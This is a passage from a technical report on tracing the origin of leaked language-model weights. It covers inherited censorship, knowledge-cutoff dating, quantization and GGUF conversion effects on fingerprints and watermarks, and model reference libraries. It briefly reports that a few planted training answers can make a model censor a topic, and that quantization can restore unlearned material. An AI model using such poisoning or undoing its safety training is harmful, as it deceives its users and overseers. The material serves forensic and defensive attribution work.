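The argument from censorship works best when one company trains a model from scratch for its home market. Many models have a more complicated history. Naseh and colleagues put the questions that R1 had censored to several of its relatives:

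| Model | Developer | Base model | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek's own | 100% (by selection) |
| V3 | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek's own | 13.4% |
| Four distilled models | DeepSeek, China | Alibaba's Qwen | 0.26–0.30% |
| Two distilled models | DeepSeek, China | Meta's Llama | 0.15–0.25% |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, United States | R1 | 0% |

Perplexity made R1 1776 by training R1 further on 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics. According to Naseh and colleagues, the new model kept R1's performance on reasoning benchmarks. An analyst who judged R1 1776 by its political answers would miss that it was built on a Chinese model. Comparing its weights with R1's should reveal the connection. The refusal direction probably would too, since Perplexity was retraining the model's political answers and not its response to harmful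 requests.

A Western developer that builds on a Chinese model without removing its censorship may inherit it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance of opinion. A model can stop refusing and drop the stock statements but still favour the Chinese government in its choice of facts, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Perplexity's success. Naseh and colleagues also compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers from the original R1, using two OpenAI models as judges. One judged R1's answers more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and the other in 62.5 per cent. They judged accuracy in general, so the results don't settle whether R1 1776 still favours the Chinese government. Any bias left over from the base model wouldn't prove that the developer is Chinese.

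Distillation is less predictable. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it, but the table shows that hardly any of it transferred to DeepSeek's own distilled models. DeepSeek made them with about 800,000 examples of R1's output, which probably included few sensitive questions. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Ten examples with a fixed refusal were enough to reach 98.5 per cent. They trained a Qwen model, so a Western base model might respond differently. Still, a foreign developer's model could acquire the pattern by accident from a few of R1's answers, and a forger could plant it with equally few.

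DeepSeek's distilled Llama models show that different kinds of evidence can diverge widely. Their political answers contain almost no sign of Chinese origin. Xu and Sheng included a distilled DeepSeek model among the descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, and its refusal direction had similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of four other descendants. These similarities correctly point to Meta's base model, but DeepSeek developed the distilled model.

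### From a censored model to its developer

The more foreign developers build on Chinese models, the less strongly censorship points to a Chinese developer. Suppose an analyst has 100 equally likely candidates. Forty come from Chinese developers using Chinese base models, and 30 of those show clear censorship. Another 20 come from foreign developers using Chinese base models, and 10 of those show it. The remaining 40 have no Chinese base and don't show it. If the leaked model is censored, it must have a Chinese base, but the probability that its developer is Chinese is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. If it isn't censored, that probability is still 10 out of 60, or about 17 per cent.

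These numbers are invented, and distillation or planted answers would make even the base model's identity less certain. But foreign use of Chinese models is common enough to matter. According to iHLS, CAISI's report on DeepSeek found that modified Chinese models outnumbered those from leading American firms on platforms such as Hugging Face.

A clear pattern of refusals and stock statements is therefore good evidence that somebody prepared the model, its base model or some of its training data for the Chinese market. They need not be Chinese, because the rules depend on whom a service is for, and a foreign company serving the public in China would have the same reason to comply. A milder tendency to agree with Beijing may show only that the model learned from Chinese text. Neither pattern reveals the nationality of the last developer. Even firmly identifying a Chinese company would not show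 whether the state was responsible.

The analyst should next compare the weights with those of published Chinese models. If one matches, the censorship probably came from that model and provides little further evidence about who did the later training. If none matches, it becomes more likely that the weights are from an unreleased Chinese model or from a non-Chinese model that learned from censored answers.

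## Dating a model from what it knows

The most recent events a model knows about show roughly when its developer trained it. An analyst can compare that date with the dates of the candidates' models and rule out those that don't fit. The files also contain some dates, though most are easy to change.

### Four different dates

"Knowledge cutoff" can mean several dates. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes, and the self-reported cutoff is the date the model outputs when prompted for it. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model does markedly worse on tests of its knowledge. Training may end months later, because developers need time to prepare the data and usually finish with fine-tuning that contains little news.

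Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, compared these dates for dozens of models, including the following:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops found by testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | August 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | May 2025 |
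| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 | August 2025 |

A model's self-reported cutoff is the least useful evidence, because the model mostly learns that answer from fine-tuning. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked two OLMo 2 models for the current year in ten ways. The answers varied before fine-tuning and were always 2023 afterwards. When they put another year in the system prompt, models gave that year 94.6 per cent of the time.

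A model can also memorize another model's cutoff. The September 2021 date that gpt-oss-120b gave was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave the same date, and so did the open model OpenChat 3.5. All three may have learned it from old ChatGPT answers. In other cases the date comes from the chat template. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 inserts a line giving the cutoff as December 2023.

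Even a developer's own cutoff date can be ambiguous. According to Llamaha, an anonymous website that lists cutoffs, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in January 2026 but that its knowledge is reliable only through August 2025.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

An analyst measures the effective cutoff by asking the model about dated events that nobody could have predicted. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news reports from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They rejected questions whose answers anyone could have worked out in advance, such as when the Jewish New Year began in 2022. The language model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

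A program then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. These dates split the scores into segments. The program chose the dates that minimized the sum of the squared differences between each score and its segment's average, plus a fixed penalty for each date.

Suppose an unknown model appears online on 10 November 2025, and an analyst asks it 20 questions about each month from January to October. These scores are invented:

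| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the program is limited to one break, it places the break after June. The average is 15.2 before the break and 2.5 after it. The squared differences add up to 40, compared with 77 for a break after May and 96 for one after July.

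The model also answered six of the 20 July questions correctly, so its training data may not have ended in June. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses or scoring errors. When Pęzik and colleagues examined one model's answers to 252 questions about events after its cutoff, 20 had received full marks, or about 8 per cent. At that rate, six or more correct answers out of 20 would occur only about four times in a thousand, while two or more would occur almost half the time. The model therefore almost certainly learned from text written in July or later, but its two correct August answers could easily be guesses.

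The analyst can place the end of training between July and 10 November, when the files appeared. Asking the model more questions about July and August might move the earlier limit forward, but it can't move the later one back, because the developer could have kept training on the same data until the day before the upload.

With two breaks, after May and after July, the squared differences fall from 40 to 15. The program would choose two breaks if the penalty for each were less than about 25. Two breaks may therefore reflect one gradual decline rather than two rounds of training.

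GPT-5's score declined in this way on the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, falling from 1.86 for May 2024 to 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. The program found breaks in June and October, on either side of OpenAI's stated cutoff of 30 September. The scores for October and November, 0.36 and 0.29, were still higher than for any month of 2025, so the model may have learned a little from later text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

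Two other tests give similar dates for OpenAI's models. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions about American economic statistics, share prices and interest rates, and found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested how well models forecast events and found that GPT-5.1 did much worse on questions from after September 2024, although human forecasters found them about as hard as the earlier ones. They agree less well on DeepSeek-V3.2. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* puts the model's cutoff in January 2025, while Qian and colleagues' figures imply the third quarter of 2024.

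### Different cutoffs for different sources

An effective cutoff also depends on the topic. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. Its scores on general news dropped to almost nothing after September 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its financial knowledge fell to chance after mid-2021. The developer of OLMo 2 gives December 2023 as the base model's cutoff, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the model's training data and found that text from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stopped in November 2022.

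*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to study how to date a model from what it knows. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month with the lowest average perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so familiar text scores low. Anyone with the weights can calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

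For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the best match was March 2020. That was the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which its creators had included three times. For the RedPajama model, the best match was mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The rest of its data came largely from web crawls, which contained many old copies of Wikipedia pages. Filters meant to remove duplicates had missed copies that differed slightly, and over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in the data was from before 2023.

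The method therefore finds the date of the most common versions, which can be years before the newest data. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to 13 base models, it was off by 2.71 years on average. They proposed using verb tense instead. A model is likely to continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". Their estimate was the first year for which present and future verbs together were more likely than past ones. It was off by 0.85 years on average. It was exactly right for four models, a year or two early for eight and a year late for one.

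A date estimated from a model's verb tense is too coarse to separate developers who trained their models in the same year, but it is hard to fake. Prompts that named another year moved the estimate to that year only 1.7 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on text with altered years succeeded for only one of eight models. A large gap between the estimate and the date a model gives for itself could therefore show that somebody had changed the model's answer.

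### Knowing and not knowing

If a model reliably knows about an unpredictable event, some of its training came after the event, but a model that doesn't know about the event may also have been trained after it.

People go on writing about an event for years, so training data usually contains less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, but its score on the leaderboard fell from 1.5 for December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and zero for June 2025.

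Models also withhold answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions about events after its last break. Refusing would be sensible if it had no data from those months, but a developer could also train a model to refuse questions about months its data does cover. *TiEBe* (2025) found that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its stated cutoff. GPT-5 answered that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right figure from four options. Qian and colleagues found that it chose correctly for 61 per cent of the facts it had claimed not to know, against 27 per cent for chance. Multiple-choice questions that require an answer are therefore better than open ones for finding the latest date a model knows about.

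A small model may know too little for the test to work. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had no detectable cutoff because it scored close to zero across the whole date range. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained on historical text, points out that a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if it can recall earlier ones.

Fine-tuning can make a model look older. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, so its training must have ended later. But it averaged 0.22 on questions about 2023, compared with 0.62 for Meta's fine-tuned version. An analyst who dated the two models by these scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that Nemotron was older.

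Correct answers can also mislead if they don't come from the weights. A hosted model may use a search tool, and an operator can put recent facts in the system prompt. The analyst should run leaked weights offline and without a system prompt.

Recent knowledge also doesn't show when a model was first trained, or that the same organization did all the training. Someone can take a two-year-old base model and train it further on this year's news. A second, smaller stage of pre-training moved van Adrichem and colleagues' estimates for OLMo 2 forward two years, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger.

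A break in a model's test scores may not mark the end of a training stage. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's break in February 2023 may mark the end of an initial round of pre-training. But their leaderboard shows a break in the same month for models from ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral, and all ten are unlikely to have ended a round of training then. The questions may have become harder, or the web data that these companies share may have changed.

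A model's internal activations might eventually provide better evidence. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its activations for material from each stage lay along a line in the order of training. But the researchers knew the stages in advance, and an analyst with a leaked model would not.

### Dates in the files

The configuration file of a model saved with Hugging Face's Transformers library normally includes the library's version number. If that version came out in May 2025, somebody probably saved the file that month or later. That person may not have trained the model, because loading an old model and saving it again replaces the number. An old version number doesn't prove that the model is old, since developers often keep using old software. Anyone can also change the number in a text editor.

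A file's format also limits how old the file can be. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, dates from August 2023, so no GGUF file is older than that. The format's version number can narrow the date further. But free tools can convert a model to another format with little more effort than editing the configuration, and the new format again dates only the conversion.

A model's architecture can help date it and is hard to change. In May 2024, DeepSeek published a model with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier tokens. If another company's model uses this feature, it was probably made later. Removing the feature would mean altering the weights and probably training the model further to recover its performance. But the inventor of a feature can use it before publishing it, so if other evidence showed that a model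 with multi-head latent attention was from early 2024, DeepSeek would be a leading candidate.

A model's lineage also gives an earliest date for its later training. Miqu descends from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and the leaked GGUF files appeared in late January 2024. An outsider could therefore have worked out that the later training took place between those dates, and that the files date from August 2023 or later. This fits Mensch's account that pre-training ended when Mistral 7B was released, in late September 2023.

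### Narrowing the list of candidates

Dates are most useful for ruling out particular models. If a leaked model reliably knows about events in December 2024, it can't be an unmodified copy of the GPT-4o version released that August. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* treats the release date as a strict upper limit on a model's knowledge if the developer doesn't later update the weights or system prompt.

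The analyst can also ask the leaked model and the candidates the same questions, at the same numerical precision if possible, and compare their monthly scores. *HindsightBench* (2026) tested 15 models from seven vendors and found that its main measure of how much they drew on later knowledge changed with quantization. That measure is different from the cutoff, but the result is a reason to be cautious when dating quantized leaks.

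A date rarely narrows the candidates to one company. If the leaked model's last break is in December 2024, give or take a month, that date fits seven of the more than 40 models on Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, from five companies: Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, xAI and Z.ai. A break in July 2024 would fit three DeepSeek models and two Mistral models. A less common date can be more helpful, as when a May 2025 cutoff pointed observers to DeepSeek, but any company could have collected data up to the same month.

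Ruling out a company's published models also doesn't rule out the company, which may have trained others it never released. To rule out the company, the analyst would have to show that it could not have trained such a model at any point in the interval, for example because it didn't yet exist or lacked access to enough computing power.

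## What quantization and format conversion destroy

Leaked weights often circulate as quantized copies, because a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware. One user suspected that Miqu's leaker had quantized the model to remove Mistral's watermark. Quantization destroys evidence that depends on exact numbers, such as file hashes. It does little damage to broad patterns in the weights, and none to the tokenizer. An analyst can therefore usually establish a quantized model's lineage, but may not be able to tell which of several nearly identical checkpoints leaked.

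### Rounding a block of weights

Most methods divide the weights into blocks and store each weight as a small integer, with one scale for the whole block. *AMS-QUANT* (2025) gives the usual formula for the integer *q* that replaces a weight *w*:

q = round(w / s), where s = max|w| / M

Here max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block, and M is the largest integer the format allows. To run the model, the software multiplies each integer by the scale *s*. This recovers each weight only approximately, because many values of *w* give the same integer.

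The older formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, use blocks of 32 weights. Its newer "K-quants" use blocks of 256, but *Llamas on the Web* (2026) explains that each group of 32 weights within a block still has its own scale. miqudev uploaded Miqu in three K-quant formats.

Suppose a block contains the 16 weights below and their negatives, which together are roughly normally distributed. At 4 bits the integers run from −7 to 7, so M is 7. The largest weight is 2.10, which makes the scale 0.30.

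| Original weights | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.44 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.53, 0.63, 0.72 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.83, 0.95 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 1.08, 1.23 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 1.42 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 1.68 | 6 | 1.80 |
| 2.10 | 7 | 2.10 |

Multiplying each original weight by its restored value and adding the 32 products gives 30.90. The squared lengths of the two lists are 30.35 and 31.68, so their cosine similarity is 30.90/√(30.35 × 31.68), or 0.997.

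The similarity for this block is slightly higher than for most. Rounding errors are spread fairly evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so their average square is s²/12. If the weights have an average square of 1, the similarity is about 1/√(1 + s²/12). The largest of 32 such weights is typically about 2.35, which gives a similarity of 0.99999 at 8 bits, 0.995 at 4 bits and 0.97 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, it would be about 0.8 if the only levels were −1, 0 and 1, but real 2-bit formats place their levels more carefully. An unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block, which is one reason to keep blocks small.

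All these figures are far above the average of 0.034 that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models. Quantization also has little effect on weaker similarities. CodeLlama's similarity to Llama 2 was 0.533, and rounding CodeLlama to 4 bits should lower it only to about 0.530 if the rounding errors are unrelated to Llama 2's weights.

However, quantization destroys the exact weight values, the file's original hash, and anything recorded in the last few bits of each weight. It also erases the bit patterns that distinguish the two common 16-bit formats developers use, so the original format can't be identified from the rounded integers.

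Quantization also leaves its own trace. A block restored from 4 bits contains at most 16 different values, evenly spaced, so an analyst can recognize a 16-bit file converted from a 4-bit one. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trace in models' internal activity. The researchers gave the same prompts to a 16-bit model and its 8-bit and 4-bit copies, then trained a classifier to tell the three apart. Its accuracy was almost perfect from the first quantized layer and still above 80 per cent in the last third of the model. A classifier given only the models' text did no better than chance, which suggests that quantization has little effect on writing style.

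Developers can train a model for a particular low-precision format, so a quantized file may be the developer's own rather than an outsider's conversion. In *numbat*, burner22 describes a disputed anonymous upload as a training checkpoint stored in 4 bits.

### Why sibling checkpoints can look the same

In the block above, every weight between 1.05 and 1.35 becomes a 4. A second checkpoint saved slightly later in the same training run might have the same largest weights in this block, with the others all changed by less than 0.01. If none of them has crossed a rounding boundary, both checkpoints produce the same 32 integers and the same scale, so nobody could tell from this block which checkpoint it came from.

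Researchers encountered this problem while studying unlearning, in which a developer trains a model a little further to make it forget something. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantizing an unlearned model can bring back the forgotten material, because rounding removes many of the small changes that suppressed it. The effect is stronger at 4 bits than at 8, since the 4-bit step is about 16 times as wide. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that two unlearning methods changed only 0.7 and 0.9 per cent of the updated weights by at least half a 4-bit step.

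A smaller change can still alter the integer if the weight is close to a boundary. If the change is smaller than the step, the chance of this is roughly the change divided by the step. A change of 0.003 with a step of 0.30 would alter about one integer in a hundred. In a model with seven billion weights, that is about 70 million integers, so two entire files will rarely be identical even if many of their blocks are. Someone who has both originals can therefore usually tell which one a quantized file came from, so *QUAIL* (2026) goes too far for this case when it describes the quantized models as indistinguishable once a substantial fraction of their weights round to the same values.

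A developer can quantize each of its checkpoints with the same program and settings used for the leak, then compare the resulting integers with the leaked ones. The right checkpoint should match on every integer, while the sibling in this example would match on 99 per cent of them. If the program used sample text to choose its rounding, as GPTQ and some other methods do, the developer would also need the same sample text for an exact comparison.

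Outsiders usually don't have the private checkpoints, so they can identify a quantized model's family but not the checkpoint it came from. Cosine similarity with a published relative doesn't help much, because 4-bit rounding alone lowers it by about 0.005, while a difference of 0.003 per weight would lower it by less than 0.00001.

### Converting to GGUF

The quantized copies that people run at home are usually in the GGUF format. According to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' file format register PRONOM, such a file begins with the letters "GGUF" and a version number. An analyst can therefore recognize one on a seized disk even if somebody has renamed it.

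GGUF puts the weights and everything needed to run them into one file. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists the standard fields, most of which are optional. A typical conversion has these effects:

| Developer's files | Quantized GGUF file |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | Integers and scales |
| Developer's names for the tensors | Standard names |
| Model dimensions | Kept, because the software needs them |
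| Tokens, their IDs and the merge list | Normally kept |
| Chat template | Kept if the converter finds one |
| Version of the Transformers library | No standard field |
| Nothing comparable | Type and version of the quantization |

Conversion to GGUF renames a tensor to the standard "attn_norm", whether the developer called it "ln1" or "input_layernorm". This would have hidden the tensor names that started the dispute over Yi.

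The tokenizer survives even extreme compression. Ollama, a service that distributes models, offers a version of Llama 3.1 70B compressed to 17 gigabytes, or about two bits per weight. Its metadata includes the merge list and the full vocabulary size of 128,256, so an analyst can compare the tokenizer as easily as they could with the original files.

Conversion can also reorder the weights. For one Llama layout, the specification includes code that splits the rows of each attention head into two halves and interleaves them, so rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 3, 2 and 4. Comparing those matrices directly with the originals would then give a low similarity, although no information is missing. The analyst has to reverse the reordering first or use a method that allows for it.

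The converter can also add clues. GGUF has optional fields for the model's author, its parent models, the source URL and who quantized it. According to its source code, llama.cpp's converter fills in missing details from the model's description, configuration and folder path. A careless leaker could therefore publish an internal project name by converting a folder named after it. But this evidence is easy to forge. Debian documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with a new name, description or chat template, and can delete any other field.

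### The copies made from Miqu

Miqu's leaker published only quantized GGUF files, but most software for fine-tuning and merging needs ordinary 16-bit weights. The Hugging Face user 152334H therefore converted the largest of the three files, which used about five bits per weight, back to 16 bits. The result is about 138 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the leaked file.

152334H gave both versions the same prompt, and the answers matched for 22 words, then diverged. The weights were nominally the same, so the difference probably came from the software. Two programs can round their intermediate results differently, and once that changes one token, every later token can change too. An analyst who compares a model with a converted copy should therefore expect similar but not identical answers.

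152334H described the converted weights as "rotated less wrongly" than in another user's earlier copy, so at least one public version of Miqu may have had its matrices in the wrong layout. The example code in 152334H's description first loaded Llama 2's tokenizer, and only a later version used one stored with the model. Someone who found 152334H's early version without its history could have mistaken 152334H's choice of tokenizer for Mistral's.

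This copy's page now lists 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges and 14 quantized versions built on it. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a merge of Miqu with itself. Its creator stacked layers 0–39, 20–59 and 40–79 of the 80-layer original into a 120-layer model, which other users then quantized again. *miquliz 120b GGUF*, on Hugging Face, alternates groups of Miqu's layers with groups from another model, lzlv.

Comparing either merge with Miqu as a whole would fail because they have different numbers of layers. An analyst who compared each layer of the merge with every layer of Miqu would find almost exact matches, and 40 of Miqu's layers would appear twice in the 103b model. In miquliz, some layers would match Miqu and others would match lzlv, so who trained the model depends on the layer.

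Errors from repeated quantization add up, but most of the error comes from the coarsest step. The uploader of *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* on Hugging Face converted the 5-bit file to 8 bits and then to 4 or fewer. By the estimate used above, rounding to 5 bits, then to 8 and then to 4 leaves a similarity of 0.994 with the original, compared with 0.995 for rounding straight to 4.

miqudev's *miqu-1-70b.q5_K_M.gguf* gives a SHA-256 hash for the largest leaked file, but it can't identify 152334H's version or anything made from it. The written descriptions lasted longer. A later copy, Hugging Face's *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*, is in yet another quantized format but still has 152334H's old text, including the code that loads Llama 2's tokenizer.

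### Fingerprints and watermarks at 8 and 4 bits

In most published tests, fingerprints survive moderate quantization. Zhang and colleagues used ATTNDIFF to compare models from four families with their GPTQ-quantized copies, and most pairs had a similarity close to 1.0 at both 8 and 4 bits. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower. This is good evidence that quantization rarely causes ATTNDIFF to miss a relationship, though the method still has a problem with false matches. Zhu and colleagues' weight test also easily linked Miqu's quantized files to Llama 2.

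*RAFP* is an exception. Its fingerprint was still easy to detect at 8 bits, but detection fell considerably at 4 bits. The model's performance on a general knowledge test fell too, which the paper points out would make the copy less valuable to a thief. That is somewhat reassuring for a company protecting its product, but an investigator may still have to identify a damaged copy.

Watermarks vary more, because a developer can plant them in different ways. Some affect the model's choice of words, which a statistical test can detect in ordinary text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found no visible difference in detection between 4 and 8 bits for several of these. This is because quantization methods try to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. *OpenStamp* (2026) also found that detection stayed high at both precisions, with a false-positive rate of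 1 per cent. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning on text without the watermark was much more effective at removing it than quantization.

Other watermarks consist of secret prompts to which the model gives planted answers. These can be more fragile, since a small change in the weights may change which answer the model gives. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) planted several acceptable answers for each prompt and tested the model after quantization to 4 bits. For one prompt, an answer that had accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the detections disappeared, while another rose to over 40 per cent. A developer who had planted only the first answer would have lost that prompt as evidence.

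*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) protects against such losses by spreading an error-correcting code over many answers, and reports that the code remained readable at 8 and 4 bits. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that its mark also survived at both precisions while a rival method's did not, although the tests used about the same number of queries (1,000 and 1,024). Whether quantization removes a planted mark therefore depends heavily on the mark's design. These results stop at 4 bits, but Miqu's smallest file averages about 3.

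A developer can also put the mark directly in the weights, for example to give each customer a slightly different copy. If the mark is spread over enough weights, it can survive rounding even when each change is far smaller than the rounding step.

A developer could mark each customer's copy by adding 0.001 to some weights and subtracting 0.001 from others in a secret pattern. With a step of 0.30, this changes only about one of the stored integers in 300. To check a leak for the mark, the developer subtracts the original weights from the restored ones, reverses the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and takes the average. If the mark is present, the expected average is 0.001. Rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.30/√12, or 0.087, per weight. Averaging over a million weights reduces the noise to 0.000087, so the expected average is more than 11 standard deviations above zero.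 With only a thousand marked weights, it would be 0.4 standard deviations above zero, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The same calculation could tell two sibling checkpoints apart without reproducing the exact quantization, but it requires the original weights, which normally only the developer has. It also assumes that nobody has trained the leaked copy further, since further training would also change the weights.

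Some developers quantize a model before giving it to customers, as one user said Mistral had done with Miqu. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a watermark for such cases. The developer inserts it before quantization and reinforces it afterwards by adjusting the quantized model. A customer could still weaken the watermark by quantizing the model more coarsely.

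## Reference libraries of known models

To find out where a model came from, an analyst usually has to compare it with models whose origin is known. A reference library is a collection of such models or their fingerprints. Existing libraries cover many openly published models but not the ones that companies keep secret. A larger library also makes it more likely that one of its models will match by chance.

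### The precedent from digital forensics

Investigators have had a library of this kind for ordinary software since 2001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the National Software Reference Library in 1999 at the request of the FBI, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and the National Institute of Justice. *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library* (Mead, 2006) describes the library's three parts: a physical collection of commercial software, a database of every file in it, and a smaller data set that NIST publishes each quarter. The published set includes two hashes for each file and details such as its name and size, according to *Testing the National Software Reference Library* (2012).

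NIST (2016) presents the data set as a way to reduce the work of deciding which files on a seized computer matter as evidence. According to an older NIST overview, a typical desktop computer held 10,000 to 100,000 files. A program sets aside the files that match the data set, and a person examines the rest.

Someone with a seized server full of models could use a model library to set aside unmodified copies of public models. For attribution, the matches are the useful result, but matching hashes isn't enough. Unlike commercial software, which most people run as supplied, models are often fine-tuned, quantized or converted, and each of these changes the hash.

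NIST also keeps the original software. According to Forensics Wiki's *National software reference library*, the collection has more than 21,000 software packages, with the original packaging and discs for 15,000 of them. Anyone who doubts a hash can therefore ask NIST to compute it again. A model library has even more reason to keep full copies, because researchers keep inventing new fingerprints and can't calculate them from old ones.

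### What an entry should hold

A complete entry for one model would include the following:

| Part of the entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Hashes of all files | Recognizing an exact copy in seconds |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Comparing merge lists and special tokens |
| Configuration | Choosing which models to compare in detail |
| Weights, or invariants calculated from them | Testing lineage after fine-tuning or quantization |
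| Sampled outputs, with the prompts and settings | Comparing models through an interface |
| Monthly scores on dated questions | Comparing effective cutoffs |
| Record of how the library obtained the files | Checking that the label is right |

The source of each entry's files matters because a mislabeled entry would cause a wrong attribution every time it matched. At least two sets of files circulated as LLaMA in March 2023, so anyone adding one of them to a library would have needed to record which set it was and where it came from.

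An entry should also record the developer separately from the parent model. Cisco's published definition of model lineage counts two models as related only if the weights of one derive from the other's, directly or through distillation. By this definition, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B are unrelated, although Meta trained both. A library that held only the smaller model would probably not help identify the larger one from its weights, so it needs an entry for every model that a developer trains separately. The library's documentation also has to state which definition it uses, since Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent. Cisco labels doubtful pairs independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, while later checks may catch a missed relationship.

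### Existing collections

The largest reference library is Hugging Face, though it wasn't built as one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models there and arranged them into family trees using the parent listed in each model's record. But uploaders often leave the parent out, and *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) concluded that most models on such sites were too poorly documented to attribute. It reconstructed family trees from the weights instead, including one network of over 500 models. Models can also disappear from Hugging Face, since uploaders can delete them and rights holders can have copies removed, as Meta did with LLaMA.

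*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a single map of models in which each link records how somebody changed one model's weights into another's, but acknowledges that most of the structure is unknown. *Model Maps* (2026) covers only 15 model families, mapped by hand from technical reports. Such reports can reveal dependencies that leave no trace in the weights, but only if the developers chose to disclose them.

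In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit with a library for identifying models. The library contained fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers, each calculated from public weights. According to the documentation, *Model Provenance Kit*, the program keeps only references of roughly the same size as the unknown model, checks for exact matches, calculates a similarity score for each remaining reference and lists the best three. The size filter uses four ranges and allows a difference of one range, so the scan would apparently skip the true parent of an 8-billion-weight model pruned from one with 70 billion.

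A more serious weakness is that the kit reports a confirmed match whenever two models have matching architectures, even though Cisco's own definition excludes shared architecture as evidence of lineage. In Cisco's tests the kit did distinguish Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, but the documented rule would wrongly match two independent models with the same configuration. Analysts should rely on the kit's separate identity score, which uses only the weights.

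*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared Cisco's library of 184 models with a library of 1,159 models from the company VAIL, whose fingerprints come from the scores that models give to possible next tokens. For each of Nvidia's Nemotron models, Chang and colleagues found the nearest 100 models in VAIL's library and calculated the share that were Alibaba's Qwen models. This share averaged 28.1 per cent for Nemotron models that Nvidia had built on Qwen and 3.9 per cent for those built on Llama. Using the nearest 15 models in Cisco's library, the averages were 20.9 per cent and zero.

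These percentages depend heavily on what a library contains. Qwen models made up 14.9 per cent of the nearest neighbours of Google's models in VAIL's library, but they also made up 14.9 per cent of the whole library, so this is no evidence of a connection. Individual models can also differ greatly from the averages. At least one Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours.

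### The missing models

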